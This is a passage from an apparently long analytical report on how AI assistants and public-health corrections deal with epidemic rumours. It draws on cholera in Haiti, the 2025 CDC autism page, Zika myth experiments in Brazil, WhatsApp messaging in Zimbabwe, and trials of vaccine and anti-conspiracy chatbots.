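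| Report the dispute | Residents blame the base, and the UN denies it. | Some people blame Vodou priests, who deny it. |

An assistant that repeated the official position would have been right about the powder rumour but wrong about the one blaming the soldiers. The UN was judging its own conduct, as were the aid agencies in Beni. It is also unclear whose position the assistant should have repeated, because Haiti's health minister was calling cholera an "imported disease" while the UN denied importing it. Consulting more institutions would not have helped much, because the WHO is part of the UN and the CDC had political reasons for caution. Their reluctance to blame the soldiers was therefore not independent confirmation that the soldiers were innocent.

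Reporting the dispute would at least have told a Haitian user that the UN's denial was open to question. The same neutrality about the powder rumour would have been dangerous. People were killing the priests, and a reader told only that some blame the priests and the priests deny it would have no reason to think them innocent.

People could already weigh the evidence in October 2010. A disease-monitoring bulletin of 26 October, reposted in Haiti Coram Deo's *Biosurveillance Update* (2010), regarded the outcry against the base as the kind of blame that often appears in unusual epidemics. Its writers checked anyway, and found that Kathmandu had issued a cholera alert on 23 September. By 29 October the Jamaica Observer (2010) was able to report the Nepalese outbreak, the soldiers' dates of arrival and the concentration of cases downriver. It also reported that local politicians were stoking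 the suspicion, which was a reason to check their claims but did not make them false.

An assistant also has to judge how much each denial is worth. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the soldiers were the source ÷ chance of it if they were not)

A negative result from a test that usually misses cholera bacteria could not rule out the base as the source. As an invented example, if the timing, the place and the broken pipe had already made it 75% likely that the soldiers were the source, the odds would be 3 to 1. If the laboratory missed cholera in contaminated water 80% of the time and always reported clean water as negative, a negative result would multiply those odds by 0.8. They would fall to 2.4 to 1, a probability of about 71%.

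In October 2010, the right answer was still an uncertain one. The genetic comparison with Nepal was ten months away, and an assistant that stated the soldiers' guilt as fact would have gone beyond the evidence when people were already angry enough to riot. It could have called the rumour plausible, reported the UN's denial, and explained that testing the soldiers and comparing bacteria from both countries would help settle it. Its most urgent advice, to treat drinking water and rehydrate the sick quickly, would have been the same whoever had brought the disease.

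Some true rumours cannot be confirmed from published sources. If a woman in Beni had asked an assistant in 2019 whether men from aid agencies were demanding sex for jobs, it could not have confirmed this, because almost nobody had published anything about it. But it should not have told her that there was no evidence, since she might have been a victim or witness herself. It could have explained how to report abuse confidentially.

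An assistant still does not need to reconsider every piece of official guidance. The people who write advice on rehydration salts have usually examined far more evidence than an assistant can find in a few seconds, so their advice is strong evidence. Official guidance is weaker evidence when the institution has something to lose from the answer, or when it changes its answer without new evidence.

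### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

On 19 November 2025, the CDC changed a vaccine safety page to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim (The Transmitter, *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*). A spokesman for the US health department told Bloomberg Law that the change reflected "gold standard" science (*CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*). But the research had not reversed. The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that more than 40 high-quality studies in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people, had found no connection between vaccines and autism (Guts and Growth, *CDC Website Changed to Include False Claims About Autism and Vaccines*, 2025).

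An assistant that followed the CDC would have given parents one answer on 18 November and a different one two days later. One that reported a dispute between the CDC and paediatricians would have made the question look open. According to *RFK Jr.’s CDC fills its autism webpage with anti-vaxxer talking points*, the CDC's autism page still had the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism*", with a footnote saying it remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. If a program that searches the web for short passages had picked up only the heading, it would have given the right answer but cited a page that argued against it.

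The new wording relied on the fact that no number of studies can rule out every possible link. UN officials had reasoned similarly in Haiti when they dismissed strong evidence because it was not conclusive. Demanding certainty can prolong belief in a false claim or delay acceptance of a true one, so an assistant has to apply the same standard of evidence whichever side asks for proof. By that standard, the evidence against a link between vaccines and autism is about as strong as such evidence gets.

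No published test seems to have compared assistants' answers to ordinary questions about vaccines and autism before and after the change. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered that no credible scientific evidence supported a link between the two. A model trained before November 2025 would probably still give that answer without searching the web, but one that searches might now find the CDC page first. Researchers could ask each assistant the question with search switched on and off, and record whether the answer changes and which pages it cites. Tests of whether an assistant will write vaccine disinformation on request do not show what it tells most parents, who are not asking for disinformation.

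Many of those parents are unsure. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) reports that in April 2025, 63% of US adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism. It warns that the new page may create an ambiguity that people can exploit to spread false stories online.

### Does openness help false rumours?

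One objection to weighing unverified claims is that it lends credibility to false ones. Unlike the one in Haiti, most rumours that officials deny do not turn out to be true, and people who learn that one denial was a lie may stop believing the others. This seems to have happened in Pakistan, where a true story about a sham vaccination campaign made a false one about sterilisation easier to believe. An assistant that treats every circulating claim as a serious possibility could do similar damage, and anyone able to plant a false claim online could exploit this.

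In Pakistan, the damage began with a real deception, and officials could not have undone that damage with a denial. In Haiti, some people feared that publishing evidence against the peacekeepers would cause more violence. Piarroux and colleagues observed that early publications on the imported origin did not worsen the unrest, and they hoped that settling the question would reduce suspicions of a cover-up. Their observation had no comparison group. Still, the riots of November 2010 happened while the UN was denying the rumour, so the denial evidently did not prevent unrest.

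Checking a claim also doesn't require treating it as likely. For *Padon pa geri maleng*, Dunavan (2017) interviewed Louise Ivers, a doctor who ran the cholera work of the charity Partners in Health. When the charity planned a vaccination campaign, someone told a Haitian radio station that it was experimenting on Haitians. The claim was false, because the WHO had already approved the vaccine after tests elsewhere. The organisers still stopped for several weeks and testified before a national bioethics committee, which let Haitians examine the accusation, before going ahead. The delay left people unvaccinated for longer during an epidemic, but an assistant can often check a claim like this in seconds because the approval and the earlier trials are public.

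Like "Ebola business", the Pakistani rumours mixed true and false claims. A parent who asked in 2012 whether vaccinators were American spies needed to hear that the CIA had used a sham vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, and that this gave no reason to think polio drops sterilise girls.

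## Corrections about Zika and yellow fever in Brazil

A clear, accurate correction from officials can still leave people with less accurate beliefs than they had before. Carey, Chi and colleagues found this in Brazil when they tested messages that countered Zika rumours (*The effects of corrective information about disease epidemics and outbreaks*, 2020). Similar messages about yellow fever were more effective.

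Mosquitoes spread both diseases, but Brazilians knew yellow fever much better. During the Zika epidemic of 2015–2016, an alarming number of babies were born with microcephaly, an abnormally small head. Zika infection during pregnancy was the cause, but rumours blamed vaccines or the larvicides that kill young mosquitoes in water. Another rumour was that genetically modified mosquitoes were spreading Zika. According to Scientific American's *Attempts at Debunking “Fake News” about Epidemics Might Do More Harm*, authorities banned a pesticide that people wrongly blamed for microcephaly.

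### What Brazilians believed

Carey and colleagues first surveyed 1,532 Brazilians face to face in May 2017. More than 63% agreed that genetically modified mosquitoes had spread Zika, and over half accepted the stories about vaccines or larvicides. The false beliefs were clearly common, though some respondents may have agreed with a statement they had never thought about.

Most respondents also knew that mosquitoes carry Zika and that casual contact does not spread it. Only 40% knew that it can spread through sex, according to Medical News Bulletin's *Health information campaigns to correct misperceptions in disease outbreaks*. Many people must therefore have known that mosquitoes carry Zika while holding a false belief about modified mosquitoes. A correction had to remove the false belief without weakening the true one.

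### The three experiments

The researchers then ran three online experiments with Brazilian adults, two on Zika (2017 and 2018) and one on yellow fever (2018). They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In each, they randomly assigned participants to read corrective information or to a control group, so a difference in the groups' later answers could be attributed to the correction.

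The Zika messages followed the form that the WHO used on its website. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, described them in Science Friday's *When A Correction May Not Be Helpful* (2020). The messages said there was no evidence that modified mosquitoes caused the outbreak, and that the region's ordinary mosquitoes were spreading the virus. They also said there was no evidence that vaccines or larvicides caused microcephaly.

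Participants then answered questions about these rumours and about other claims, some true and some false, that were not in the messages. They also said whether they supported mosquito control policies and whether they intended to protect themselves.

| Measure | Result of the Zika corrections | What this result alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the targeted rumours | Generally no measurable change | The messages are useless but harmless |
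| Other beliefs about Zika | Several became less accurate | The messages do harm |
| Support for mosquito control | No measurable change | The messages are useless but harmless |
| Intention to take precautions | No measurable change | The messages are useless but harmless |

Scientific American reports that the correction significantly reduced belief in six of nine accurate facts about the epidemic. Dartmouth's *Lessons Learned From Addressing Myths About Zika and Yellow Fever Outbreaks* (2020) reports this loss of accuracy in both the 2017 and the 2018 data, so it is unlikely to have been a chance result in one sample. A health ministry that had asked only about the three rumours would have missed the loss, and might have decided to send the messages in the belief that they could do no harm.

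The yellow fever messages were more effective at correcting false beliefs, but they did not increase support for mosquito control or make people more likely to say they would take precautions. If the ministry had measured only the targeted beliefs, it would have called this campaign a success, although people would have been no better protected.

### Why accurate beliefs might have suffered

The researchers suggest a "tainted truth" effect. Someone who learns that one thing they heard about Zika was false may start to doubt everything else they heard about it, including what was true.

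This can be a reasonable reaction. As an invented example, suppose a woman has heard many claims about Zika from her neighbours. She thinks it equally likely that 90% of what they say is right or that only 50% is. Her confidence in any one claim is:

½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%

She then learns that one claim was false. This was five times as likely if the neighbours are wrong half the time as if they are wrong a tenth of the time, so the chance that they are the reliable kind falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Her confidence in each of their other claims becomes:

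1/6 × 90% + 5/6 × 50% ≈ 57%

If one of those claims is that Zika can spread through sex, she now doubts something true and useful.

But this explanation only partly fits the results. The woman in the example believed the correction, so she would have dropped the false claim. In Brazil, belief in the targeted rumours generally did not fall measurably, and it would be odd for people to doubt their other beliefs because of a correction they had not accepted. Perhaps the contradiction confused them. Some may also have remembered that something was wrong with the story about mosquitoes, but not which part. The experiments did not test these possibilities against each other.

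The side effect does not always occur. Two of the researchers, Carey and Nyhan, later tested fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada with different colleagues. The fact-checks immediately reduced the false beliefs they targeted, and belief in true claims fell slightly in only one of six survey rounds. But the improvement had disappeared by the next round, some weeks later. Fact-checks denying that China had built the virus as a weapon also reduced belief that it had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, a claim the researchers first classed as false but later treated as unresolved.

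### The WhatsApp messages in Zimbabwe

A correction seems to have worked much better in Zimbabwe in 2020, soon after the government imposed a COVID-19 lockdown. For *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) worked with Internews, the organisation behind Liberia's rumour tracker, and Kubatana, a Zimbabwean civil society group. Kubatana had been sending out information on civil and human rights for years and had over 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. It sent messages in English, Shona and Ndebele. The first week's message explained how the virus spread and why people should keep their distance, and the second week's debunked a viral claim about fake cures.

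The researchers could not fairly withhold health information during a pandemic, so they randomised when people received it. Each week, about half of Kubatana's 133 broadcast lists of subscribers got the message on Monday and the rest got it on Saturday. All subscribers received a short survey on Thursday, when only the first half had received the message. Kubatana also sent its usual newsletter in between, which made people less likely to scroll back for the answers.

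People who had received the message answered about 7 percentage points more of the factual questions correctly, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. To measure behaviour, the researchers used a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without saying so directly. Some respondents saw four harmless activities and reported only how many they had done in the past three days. Others saw the same four plus a fifth, visiting friends or family during the lockdown. The difference between the averages gives the share who had made such a visit:

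share who visited = average count with five activities − average count with four

For example, averages of 2.37 and 2.00 would mean that 37% had visited someone. That was the estimated share among people who had not yet received the message. Among those who had, the estimate was 7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A fall of 30 points is surprisingly large next to a gain of 7 points in knowledge, and the estimate is imprecise. The 868 responses fell into four groups of about 217, depending on the day of the message and the length of the list. If the number of activities had a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of the effect would be roughly:

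√(4 × 1² ÷ 217) ≈ 0.14

The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 3 to 57 points. The message probably reduced visits, but the true effect could be far smaller than 30 points. The effects were also strangely similar in both weeks, even though by the second week everyone had received the advice on distancing and the new message was about cures. With only 283 responses that week, the similarity may be due to chance.

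Only 1% to 2% of subscribers answered the survey, and all of them had chosen to hear from Kubatana. Response rates and respondents' characteristics were similar in the two groups, which supports comparing them, but the result may not hold for people who distrust organisations like Kubatana. The survey also came only three days after the message.

Most importantly, the knowledge questions in the Zimbabwe survey covered only what the messages had said. If debunking fake cures had made people doubt that soap kills the virus, the survey would have missed it, so the side effect found in Brazil could have occurred in Zimbabwe too.

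### What could explain the difference

| | Zika experiments in Brazil | WhatsApp experiment in Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Researchers, using text based on WHO information | An organisation the recipients had chosen to follow |
| Channel | Online survey | WhatsApp |
| Timing | After the 2015–2016 epidemic | Soon after the start of a lockdown |
| Content | Denials of rumours | Advice on distancing, then a denial of fake cures |
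| Beliefs measured | The rumours and other claims about Zika | Only the content of the messages |

The messenger may have been the problem. Emily Vraga, who studies health communication at the University of Minnesota, wondered in Scientific American whether the Zika messages would have worked better with clearer cues about their source. *Infodemics and health misinformation*, a review of reviews, reports that corrections work better from experts than from non-experts. But the WHO is about as expert as a source can be, so if the messenger was the problem, the Brazilian participants may not have noticed that the messages came from the WHO, or may not have trusted it. Kubatana's subscribers already knew the group, and residents of Monrovia came to know their canvassers.

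The channel may have mattered because a WhatsApp message reaches people during daily life, when they can act on it. Someone paid or invited to complete a survey may read the text only to get to the next question. The topic was also more urgent in Zimbabwe, where people had to decide that week whether to visit their relatives.

Prior knowledge might explain why the yellow fever messages did better than those about Zika, because people who already understand a disease can check a correction against what they know. The same team tested both sets of messages in Brazil through online experiments, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between Brazil and Zimbabwe. However, COVID-19 was even newer to Zimbabweans than Zika was to Brazilians, and the messages about it still worked. And in experiments summarised by The Communication Initiative, corrections from credible sources made people less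 hesitant about a Zika vaccine but not about the familiar measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Knowing about a disease may help people understand a correction, but they may still be hard to persuade if they have long-held opinions about the vaccine.

Two studies cannot separate these explanations, because the messenger, channel, topic, timing and audience all differed between them. Researchers would need to vary these factors independently. For example, they could take one correction about a new disease and one about a familiar disease, and send each in the name of the WHO or a local group, by WhatsApp or in a survey. People in all eight groups would have to answer the same questions about claims the correction did not mention.

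### The backfire effect

The Zika result is easy to confuse with the "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the false belief it targets. Nyhan and the political scientist Jason Reifler made the idea famous in 2010. In one of their experiments, American conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did.

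In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argues that other researchers and journalists exaggerated this finding. The effect appeared in only two of the five original studies. Later work found that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

Psychologists had also worried that repeating a false claim to deny it could backfire by making the claim more familiar, because familiar claims tend to seem true. This was one reason for the advice not to restate rumours, which the COVID-19 team in Côte d'Ivoire followed. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration of this effect was in an unpublished manuscript about a flu vaccine flyer. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people remembered many of the myths in it as facts.

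Researchers have since looked for familiarity backfire under conditions that ought to produce it. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a 2017 experiment in which a list of vaccine myths and facts had appeared to backfire, but found no backfire. The new version added a group that saw only the myths, labelled as myths, so they had little to remember except the false claims. It also measured each outcome with several questions, since answers to a single question are often unreliable.

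In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a denial plants a false idea in people who have never heard it. In one of their stories, a football club's chairman says that a player's absence is not due to a failed drug test. Some readers had seen no earlier mention of drugs. The researchers then asked open questions, such as how the club could avoid the situation in future, and counted answers that relied on the false explanation. Across three experiments with 1,156 people in total, they found no backfire immediately or after a week, though the evidence was mixed in the third experiment, which used stories chosen to make readers suspicious of the denial.

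That exception matters in an epidemic, when people may distrust whoever issues the denial. Many people in Haiti and eastern Congo thought officials had something to hide, just as a club chairman has a reason to hide a failed drug test. For most readers, though, repeating a rumour once to correct it appears to carry little risk.

None of this rules out the kind of harm Carey and colleagues found. Their Zika messages made other beliefs less accurate, though they did not strengthen the targeted rumours. An experiment that measures only belief in the corrected claim would not detect this harm.

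### The order of a correction

Specialists in misinformation commonly recommend four steps: state the fact, warn that a false claim is coming, explain why the claim is wrong, and state the fact again. A correction about modified mosquitoes might read:

> Ordinary mosquitoes in Brazil spread Zika, so it helps to empty containers of standing water and use repellent. Zika can also spread through sex. The claim that genetically modified mosquitoes caused the epidemic is false. Zika had already caused a large outbreak in French Polynesia, where nobody had released modified mosquitoes, and the ones released in Brazil were almost all males, which do not bite.

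The opening fact gives readers something true to remember even if they stop there. Because of the warning, they know the false claim is false before they read it. The explanation matters because, as Prike and colleagues describe, people like a complete account of why something happened. If a correction removes a false cause without offering another, they may go back to the false one. Repeating the fact makes it the last thing they read, and here it also leads to something they can do.

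Warning people that misinformation is coming may be less useful than it sounds. Carey and colleagues (2024) tested messages about election fraud in the United States and Brazil that gave people accurate information before they saw false claims. The messages worked in both countries, but in a further American experiment they worked only without the warning, which suggests that the new facts made them effective. A correction should therefore name the false claim briefly and consist mostly of facts.

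The example also repeats the advice that still holds, which might prevent the loss of accurate beliefs seen in Brazil. This is a sensible precaution, but it needs testing too.

### Judging an AI assistant's corrections

Developers can test an AI assistant's correction by having doctors check it for accuracy. This is necessary, but the Zika messages would probably have passed, since they were based on accurate information from the WHO. Researchers found the harm only by asking readers what they believed afterwards.

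A better test would randomly assign people to discuss a rumour with the assistant or to discuss something unrelated. Everyone would then rate the rumour, several true claims about the same disease and several other false ones. One simple score is:

discernment = average belief in the true claims − average belief in the false claims

Suppose a correction reduces average belief in the false claims from 50% to 40%, but also reduces average belief in the true ones from 70% to 55%. Discernment, the gap between the two, has fallen from 20 points to 15. This measure weights all claims equally, but doubting that Zika spreads through sex can lead to an infection, unlike doubting where the virus was first discovered. Researchers should therefore also report the results for each claim separately.

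The test should also ask what people intend to do, and check later what they did. About 43% of Americans in one survey believed the flu vaccine can cause flu. Correcting them reduced this false belief, but it also made people who were already very worried about side effects less willing to get vaccinated.

Conversation logs cannot replace such a test, because a user who writes "thanks, that makes sense" after a correction about mosquitoes may have stopped believing the rumour, or may now doubt that mosquitoes carry Zika. The company would have to ask users about claims that never came up in the conversation, and ask again a few weeks later, since the COVID-19 fact-checks had lost their effect by then.

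## Trials in which chatbots talked to people about vaccines

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the better evidence on whether a chatbot changes what people do. In early 2024, researchers gave parents at ten Chinese middle schools a chatbot that answered questions about the vaccine against HPV (human papillomavirus), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. Two weeks later, they checked official records to see whose daughters had been vaccinated, whereas many trials of health chatbots measure only what people believe or intend.

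### The chatbot for parents in China

The chatbot ran on GPT-4 but took its information from a database built for the trial. The researchers filled it with material from Chinese health authorities, and public health experts checked each entry. The database covered safety, prices, common rumours and how to book an appointment. Parents opened the chatbot in the messaging app WeChat. They could consult an "expert", which gave references, or a "nurse", which used a warmer tone.

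The researchers randomised whole classes, presumably because parents of classmates talk to each other. Parents in 90 classes could use the chatbot for two weeks, and coordinators sent them the link every four days. Parents in the other 90 classes got only the usual local promotion of the vaccine. The analysis covers 2,671 parents whose daughters, mostly aged 12 to 15, had not received the vaccine and had no appointment for it.

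| Result after two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual promotion (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter received the vaccine | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Parent had booked an appointment | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Parent asked a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate | 70.9%, down from 74.3% | 68.1%, down from 72.1% |
| Parent highly confident in the vaccine | 66.5%, up from 61.4% | 60.3%, up from 57.8% |
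| Average score on ten statements about HPV | 7.1, up from 6.3 | 6.2, up from 6.1 |

The published headline figure combines the first two rows. Of the parents with the chatbot, 7.1% had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, against 1.8% of the others. Most of that difference consists of appointments, which parents reported themselves. An appointment also did not guarantee a prompt injection. Families had to pay for the vaccine, and many wanted the imported version that covers nine strains, which cost US$183 a dose and often had a waiting time of half a year or more.

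The chatbot made no measurable difference to parents' willingness, so it probably did not work by persuading parents who opposed the vaccine. Nearly three quarters were willing at the start but had not yet arranged the vaccination. They may have needed a conversation about prices and clinics, or a message from the school's coordinator every four days. The other parents got no such reminders, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. A third group that received the same reminders with a link to an official web page would have helped to do so.

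Parents who opened the chatbot more than twice were about twice as likely to vaccinate or book an appointment as those who opened it less often. Parents who used the chatbot's nurse character were also about twice as likely to do so as those who used only the expert character. But parents who already planned to vaccinate had more reason to return to the chatbot, and the nurse group included everyone who had tried both characters.

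The gain in knowledge is easier to attribute to the chatbot, because a reminder doesn't teach parents about HPV. Parents improved on the six statements that tested knowledge as well as on the four about rumours. The Zika corrections in Brazil damaged accurate beliefs, but there was no sign of that here, at least on those items.

### Parents reached per additional vaccination

A health department that wants to copy the Chinese programme needs to know how many parents it must reach for one more girl to receive the vaccine:

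parents per additional vaccination = 1 ÷ (share vaccinated with the chatbot − share vaccinated without it)

With the figures for girls who actually received a dose, this gives:

17/1,294 − 1/1,377 = 1.31% − 0.07% = 1.24%

1 ÷ 0.0124 ≈ 81 parents

If bookings count as well, the difference is 7.11% − 1.82% = 5.29%, and the answer falls to about 19 parents. We don't know the long-run figure because the trial lasted two weeks. It would be close to 19 if parents kept all their appointments and those without the chatbot never caught up. It could be higher than 81 if the chatbot only led parents to act sooner when they would have acted by the summer anyway.

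The figure of 81 is also based on only 18 vaccinated girls. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 53 to 165 parents, and it should be somewhat wider because the researchers randomised whole classes. About 19% of parents in each group had dropped out or could not be matched to their first survey. If none of their daughters received the vaccine, the calculation becomes 17/1,603 − 1/1,701, and the department would have to reach about 100 parents instead of 81.

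Even reaching 100 parents for each additional vaccination may be worthwhile, because one more conversation costs very little. But "reached" here means that a teacher recruited the parent and a coordinator kept sending the link. The researchers confirmed that 81% of parents in the chatbot group used the chatbot. If only 20% did so in an ordinary programme, and the whole effect came from using it, the department would have to contact about 330 parents for each additional vaccination.

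### A chatbot against a leaflet

The Chinese trial compared its chatbot with very little. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by comparing a chatbot with good government information. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose child had not had the HPV vaccine, or who were unsure. On average, these parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100, so they were much more reluctant than the Chinese parents.

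The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group got no message. Parents in another spent at least three minutes reading 600 to 700 words from their own country's health authority. The other two groups talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated. In one group it answered in its usual style, often with bullet points, and in the other it used no more than three conversational sentences at a time.

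| Gain in intention over no message (scale of 0 to 100) | Government material | Usual-style chatbot | Short-reply chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 13.5 | 12.1 | 8.4 |
| After 15 days | 6.1 | 3.3 (could be chance) | 3.8 |
| After 45 days | 5.9 | 3.7 (could be chance) | 3.0 (could be chance) |

The trial gives good reason to doubt that a short conversation works better than a well-written page. The short-reply chatbot did measurably worse than the page immediately afterwards, although people often expect a chatty style to be more persuasive.

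There is weaker evidence that the page's effect lasted and the chatbots' did not. After 45 days, the confidence interval for the usual-style chatbot ran from −0.05 to 7.46 points, so it only just included zero. The gap of about two points between that chatbot and the page could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that all three effects shrank by more than half.

An earlier American trial by Xu and colleagues found that a GPT-4 chatbot did better than a CDC brochure. According to Sehgal and colleagues, however, parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and answered the final questions in the same sitting. Holding a parent's attention for longer is a real advantage, but a trial cannot show that conversation works better than reading if the time spent on each differs.

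No group in the Sehgal trial reported measurably more vaccinations, but the results don't rule out an effect. For the usual-style chatbot, the odds ratio after 45 days was 1.72, with an interval from 0.89 to 3.31, which is compatible with anything from a slight reduction in the odds to a trebling. The researchers had planned for 431 parents in each group but had only about 324.

### Belief, intention, vaccination and disease

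The two HPV trials give conflicting results if we look at only one outcome. In the Sehgal trial, intention to vaccinate rose without a measurable change in vaccination, while in the Chinese trial, bookings rose without any change in willingness. A parent may believe the vaccine is safe and still not intend to pay for it, or intend to vaccinate and never make the appointment.

Whether people act on an intention depends heavily on what the action involves. Sehgal and colleagues cite their earlier work on bowel cancer screening, in which a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test but not to have a colonoscopy. They also cite two trials in China in which chatbots increased pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing. Those chatbots were rule-based or combined several methods, and they were part of a health service that could deliver the vaccine or test, so people who decided to act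 had little left to arrange.

No trial here measured disease. Cervical cancer usually takes decades to develop, so researchers have to rely on what other studies show about the vaccine, which prevents roughly 90% of cancers caused by HPV. The distance is still considerable. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of unvaccinated girls would eventually develop such a cancer. Preventing one case would take:

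1 ÷ (1% × 90%) ≈ 111 additional vaccinations

At 81 parents per vaccination, that is about 9,000 parents. This assumes that every girl completes the course and would otherwise never have had it.

An older experiment tested ways to make people less willing to share false posts about COVID-19 without discouraging them from sharing true ones. In *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022) used Facebook adverts to recruit 7,498 people in Kenya and 7,794 in Nigeria. A chatbot in Facebook Messenger asked them survey questions and delivered randomly chosen treatments.

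Warning flags and suggestions of related articles, which social media companies were already using, had no effect on these intentions. With so many participants, even a fairly small effect would have shown up. But the experiment predates today's assistants, and its chatbot mainly served to survey people where they already read such posts. It provides evidence about labels on social media, but little about whether a program that argues with people can change their minds.

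| Trial | Belief | Intention | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Knowledge improved; confidence did not measurably change | No measurable change in willingness | More vaccinations and bookings in two weeks |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Reasons against the vaccine weakened; general hesitancy did not change | Rose, then mostly faded | No measurable change |
| Offer-Westort and colleagues | Not the main outcome | Labels did not change intentions to share | Not measured |

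### Answering the reason a person gives

Parents put off the HPV vaccine for different reasons. One may fear side effects, while another thinks a 12-year-old who is not sexually active doesn't need it. A chatbot can explain to the second parent that the vaccine works best before any exposure to the virus. A paragraph on side effects would not have addressed that parent's reason. In a tailored conversation, the program answers the reason the person gives, and the person can object to the answer.

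Much of the current interest in this method comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They suspected that earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had failed because their evidence was too general. Each participant described a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the belief in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the participant's evidence over three rounds, and the participant rated the statement again. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

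Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

In 2026 the journal Science issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September the researchers released corrected files, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%.

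The finding also has support from outside that dataset. Brendan Nyhan, who had worked on the Zika corrections, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced it in two experiments. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar effect on much older beliefs. There is less evidence that the change lasts, because only the first of the two original experiments included the follow-ups after ten days and two months.

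### Which part of the conversation matters

Unlike a leaflet, a conversation with an AI model is interactive, polite and adapted to the person, and it usually contains a lot of facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time to find out which of them produce the effect. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, whose average belief in their chosen theory was about 82 out of 100.

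| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to the participant as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participant warned that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts, in which the model used stories and appeals to empathy instead, did clearly worse, achieving about a third of the usual effect. The differences among the other versions could all be due to chance. But each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so it could have missed a smaller advantage from, say, seeming neutral.

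A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested how much the back-and-forth of a conversation matters. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 points after a single tailored message and 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated subject. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect. Back-and-forth may help a little, but most of the benefit seems to come from receiving relevant evidence.

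However, people have to be told why a claim is wrong. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations that answered a person's own claim reduced confidence in it more than a plain statement that it was false. Adapting the argument to the person's values was not significantly more or less effective than adapting the information.

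These results help to explain why a government page could match a chatbot in the HPV trial. Conspiracy theories come in so many versions that no leaflet can anticipate them all. Parents' worries about a vaccine are more predictable, and the people who write official material have had years to learn them. Parents in the study by Sehgal and colleagues rated the importance of reasons for not vaccinating, and on average gave side effects 70 out of 100 and their child not being sexually active 65. A page that answers the ten most common reasons already covers much of what a chatbot would address by tailoring its answers. A chatbot should have more of an advantage with an unusual question, or in an epidemic, when rumours change faster than anyone can print leaflets.

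If facts matter most, a person could use the same method, much as one canvasser in Monrovia did with residents' doubts about Ebola. But the canvasser had to ask someone else for the facts, whereas a model can find relevant evidence on almost any subject within seconds. The effect also does not seem to depend on the messenger being a machine, since it appeared in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, when participants thought the AI was human.

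Speed would matter most for rumours about events that are still unfolding. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test with 789 American adults in the days after someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Participants who suspected a conspiracy had a five-turn conversation with a model that tried to reduce their belief. Such early corrections are risky because the rumour may be true. In October 2010, a chatbot instructed to talk Haitians out of blaming the UN soldiers for cholera would have argued against the correct explanation.

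### How large the effects are and how long they last

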